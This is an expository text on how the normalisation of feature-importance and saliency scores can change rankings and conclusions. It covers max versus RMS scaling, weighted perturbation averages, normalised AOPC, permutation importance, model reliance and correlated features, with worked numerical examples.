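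The way a study treats negative scores can determine whether it finds an effect. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) tests whether importance scores from four CLIP models, which match images with text, predict where people look as a sentence unfolds. Without normalisation, the scores showed no effect. In the part of the sentence before the object, an effect appeared for all four models when negative scores were discarded, for three when the scores were shifted, and for two with a softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into shares. All the analyses started from the same scores, so a researcher who reported only one method could have reached any of these conclusions.

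The highest score is also an unstable divisor because it tends to increase with the number of pixels. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the maximum of a sample from a normal distribution rises with sample size. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 1,000 values is typically about 3.2, and the highest of a million is about 4.9. A pixel with a score of 1 would therefore get a scaled score of 0.31 in a map of 1,000 pixels and 0.20 in a map of a million.

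They recommend dividing by the root mean square of the scores instead. They don't use the standard deviation because it measures distance from the average score, whereas in these maps zero means no contribution. The root mean square is better for measuring distances between maps, while the maximum is suitable for displaying them. But dividing by the root mean square still divides every score in a vector by the same number, so (2, 0.5) and (2, 5) become (1.37, 0.34) and (0.53, 1.31), and the ranking reverses from one vector to the other as before.

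This scaling doesn't remove noise either. Binder and colleagues examined a test that replaces some of a network's weights with random values and checks how much the saliency map changes. With their scaling, two unrelated maps whose scores average zero have a mean squared difference of 2. Gradients and Integrated Gradients came close to 2 in the test. That could mean these methods respond strongly to the weights, but noisy maps would give the same result.

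### Averaging over sizes before scaling

Another approach combines several perturbation sizes before normalising. In *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Dineen, Kridel and colleagues (2024) multiply a feature's values throughout the test data by a factor p between 0 and 2, then measure the model's accuracy or a similar quantity. A factor of 1 leaves the data unchanged. They weight each result by 1 − |1 − p|, so smaller perturbations count for more. The table shows their worked example for one feature.

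| Factor p | Weight | Model performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The weighted average is about 0.86, which is 0.10 below the performance on unchanged data. The feature's final score is this drop divided by the sum of the drops for all features.

Two analysts can compare these shares if they use the same factors and weights on the same data. But the weights can determine the ranking. If the rate scores for x₁ and x₂ are (2, 0.5) at the smaller perturbation size and (2, 5) at the larger, equal weights give an average of (2, 2.75), so x₂ ranks first. Giving the smaller size 90% of the weight gives (2, 0.95), so x₁ ranks first.

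The factors also work differently for yes-or-no features, where they change how many rows have the value "yes". A factor of 2 doubles that number.

Dineen and colleagues compared their shares with shares computed from SHAP, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors are proportional, and the overlap between the top features. They report average similarities between 0.79 and 0.84, depending on the performance measure. But for a small neural network that classifies iris flowers, petal length was important according to SHAP, although perturbing it did not affect the network's performance.

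Cosine similarity can also be high when two sets of scores rank the features in opposite orders. The shares (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), for example, have a similarity of 0.92. The similarity between (2, 0.5) and (2, 5) is 0.59 both before and after normalisation, because dividing a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction.

### Faithfulness scores with different limits

Researchers also compare scores that measure the quality of an explanation. One such score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), measures faithfulness. To calculate it, they remove features in order of their importance scores, record how far the output has fallen after each removal and average these falls.

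In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show that the highest and lowest possible scores depend on the model. They start with two linear models of four features, each of which outputs 1 when all the features are 1. The first has the coefficients 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Removing the features in order from largest coefficient to smallest lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. For the second model the average is 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because its model relies mostly on one feature.

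Interactions can have an even larger effect. Two of their other models each contain two pairs of features. In the first, keeping either feature of a pair is enough to keep that pair's contribution, and in the second, both are needed. Possible scores range from 0.325 to 0.6 for the first model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the second, so the worst explanation of the second model scores higher than the best explanation of the first.

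Their correction places each result between the limits for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Both perfect explanations of the linear models now score 1. This method searches over the possible orders of removing the features to find the limits, rather than dividing by the highest observed score.

The limits also differed between the twelve language models they tested. On short reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. They found eleven studies that compared unnormalised scores across models, and warn that those studies' conclusions may be wrong.

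The table shows how similar the rankings were before and after normalisation. A correlation of 1 means that the order stayed the same.

| Dataset | Ranking of models | Ranking of explanation methods |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| AG-News articles | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The ranking of methods changes less because, for any one input and model, the formula shifts and scales every method's score by the same amounts. The ranking can change only when researchers average scores over inputs with different limits. Edin and colleagues therefore consider normalisation unnecessary for ranking methods on a single model, although they tested too few cases to rule out exceptions.

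Trying every order is impractical for long texts, so the search keeps only the best few partial orders at each step. It can still be slow. If it keeps five, a text with 100 features takes about 50,000 model runs, or roughly a minute for the language model BERT on one graphics processor. For AG-News, the search had to keep 1,000.

Normalised AOPC still depends on perturbation size. Its limits hold for one way of removing features, here usually replacing words with a blank token, and would change with a different replacement. The formula can also magnify tiny differences. If a model's possible scores run only from 0.010 to 0.012, a change of 0.001 moves the normalised score by half its range.

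### Letting the data set the size

Permutation importance doesn't require a choice of δ. It shuffles one feature's values among the rows of a dataset and leaves the other features unchanged. The score is the resulting fall in the model's performance, usually averaged over several shuffles.

If a feature has standard deviation s, two randomly chosen values of it differ by √2·s in root mean square. For a linear model with coefficient β, whose errors are unrelated to the feature, shuffling therefore raises the mean squared error by 2β²s². The perturbation is the same for every model tested on the same data, so the models' scores are comparable if they are based on the same measure of performance.

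The scale of the scores depends on the performance measure. The scikit-learn software guide *Permutation feature importance* applies the method to a linear model of diabetes progression. The table shows its scores for R² (the share of the variation the model explains) and for two error measures.

| Feature | R² | Mean squared error | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| s5, a blood measurement | 0.204 | 1,014 | 0.081 |
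| Body mass index | 0.176 | 873 | 0.064 |
| Blood pressure | 0.088 | 439 | 0.029 |

Dividing by the highest score gives 1, 0.86 and 0.43 for both R² and mean squared error. They match because R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the observed outcomes, so the unscaled scores differ by a constant factor. For percentage error, the scaled scores are 1, 0.79 and 0.36. The order is the same here, but the scikit-learn documentation warns that it can change with other measures.

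*Introduction to Feature Importance* suggests that dividing the error after shuffling by the original error can be better than subtracting when comparing models. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) define this ratio as "model reliance" in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. A value of 2 means shuffling doubles the error, and a value of 1 means shuffling leaves it unchanged. The ratio can fall below 1 if the model uses the feature in the wrong direction.

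The ratio removes the units, but it depends on the model's accuracy as well as its reliance on the feature. If shuffling raises one model's error from 10 to 20 and another's from 100 to 110, the differences are equal but the ratios are 2 and 1.1. A model can also get a higher ratio for age just because its developers improved its use of income. The difference is better for measuring how much error losing a feature adds, and the ratio is better for measuring that increase relative to the model's usual error.

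### Different datasets, weak models and correlated features

Shuffling doesn't make scores from different datasets comparable. At the two hospitals from earlier, body weight has standard deviations of 12 kg and 18 kg. The same linear model, with a coefficient of 1 for weight, therefore gives weight a score of 288 at the first hospital and 648 at the second. Dividing by the variance of the outcomes doesn't generally solve this, because that variance also depends on the patients' other features.

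We can learn little about the data from a weak model's scores. The scikit-learn documentation advises checking a model's performance on new data first, because a feature that is unimportant for a bad model could be very important for a good one. In the extreme case, a model that always predicts the average gives every feature a score of zero.

Correlated features can have very different scores in models with identical predictions. Suppose x₁ has a standard deviation of 1, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and the outcome equals x₁. All the models in the table predict the outcome perfectly on the original data.

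| Model | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 8 | 2 |

These scores differ because the models do, but the data don't favour any of the models. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose reporting the highest and lowest reliance on the feature among all models of a chosen type that predict nearly as well as a reference model. If that range is wide, a single model's score is a poor guide to whether good predictions require the feature.

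The averaging model shows how two correlated features can both seem less important than the information they share. scikit-learn suggests grouping such features and keeping one from each group. But correlation can also inflate a score. Ewald and colleagues consider the model x₁ − x₂ when x₂ is a copy of x₁ and the outcome is unrelated to both. The model always predicts zero on unshuffled data, with a mean squared error of 1. Shuffling x₁ separates it from its copy and raises the error to 3, so x₁ scores 2 even though it is unrelated to the outcome.

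*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that permutation importance violates one of the paper's reliability conditions when features are correlated or redundant. As a feature becomes closer to a copy of another, it adds less and less information, but its score may not fall towards zero.

### What permutation importance estimates

Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, derive what the score converges to in a random forest as the amount of data grows. Under their assumptions, the version in scikit-learn approaches the sum of three quantities:

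- the total Sobol' index multiplied by the variance of the outcome, which is the explained variance that would disappear if the feature were removed
- the same quantity calculated as if the feature were independent of the others
- the average squared shift in the prediction that comes from breaking the feature's links with the others

Suppose a linear model gives a feature a coefficient of 1, and the features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the feature is independent of the others, the three parts are 1, 1 and 0. If it has a correlation of 0.9 with the only other feature, the parts are 0.19, 1 and 0.81. The score is 2 in both cases. But removing the feature and retraining the model would raise the squared error by 1 in the first case and only 0.19 in the second, because the other feature contains most of the same information.

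With independent features, the score is the total Sobol' index multiplied by twice the variance of the outcome, so dividing by twice that variance gives the index, which has a clear meaning. With correlated features, this division doesn't recover the index, and Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for the third part of the score.

They also found that popular software packages compute different versions of the score. One version, which measures the error of the whole forest on rows left out of training, omits the second part. If the features are independent or have no interactions, this version approaches half the value of the others, and normalisation removes the difference. If features are both correlated and interacting, the versions can rank them differently.

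The R package *randomForest* divides the score by the standard deviation of the changes in error, which can favour irrelevant features. A feature with a mean change of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.0005 gets a scaled score of 2, while one with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5 gets 1.

Researchers disagree about what a score of zero means. Ewald and colleagues argue that permutation importance can show only whether a feature is related to the outcome on its own, and only under strong assumptions. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* argues that, for an ideal model, the score is zero exactly when the feature adds no information beyond the others. Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin predicts the outcome alone, but shuffling either one makes the model's predictions no better than chance,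 which fits the second view.

The example of x₁ − x₂ doesn't refute that view, because *A Principled Approach* assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others. Unlike an ideal model, a fitted model may use an uninformative feature, and shuffling can create combinations of feature values on which its predictions are unreliable.

Methods that perturb features differently can be comparable if they estimate the same quantity. Conditional permutation replaces a feature with a random value that is plausible given the other features. For ideal models and squared error, *A Principled Approach* shows that half of this score equals the increase in error from removing the feature and retraining. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, conditional permutation gives 0.38 and retraining gives half that, 0.19. Ordinary permutation gives 2, and the analyst would need to know the correlation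 to convert that score.
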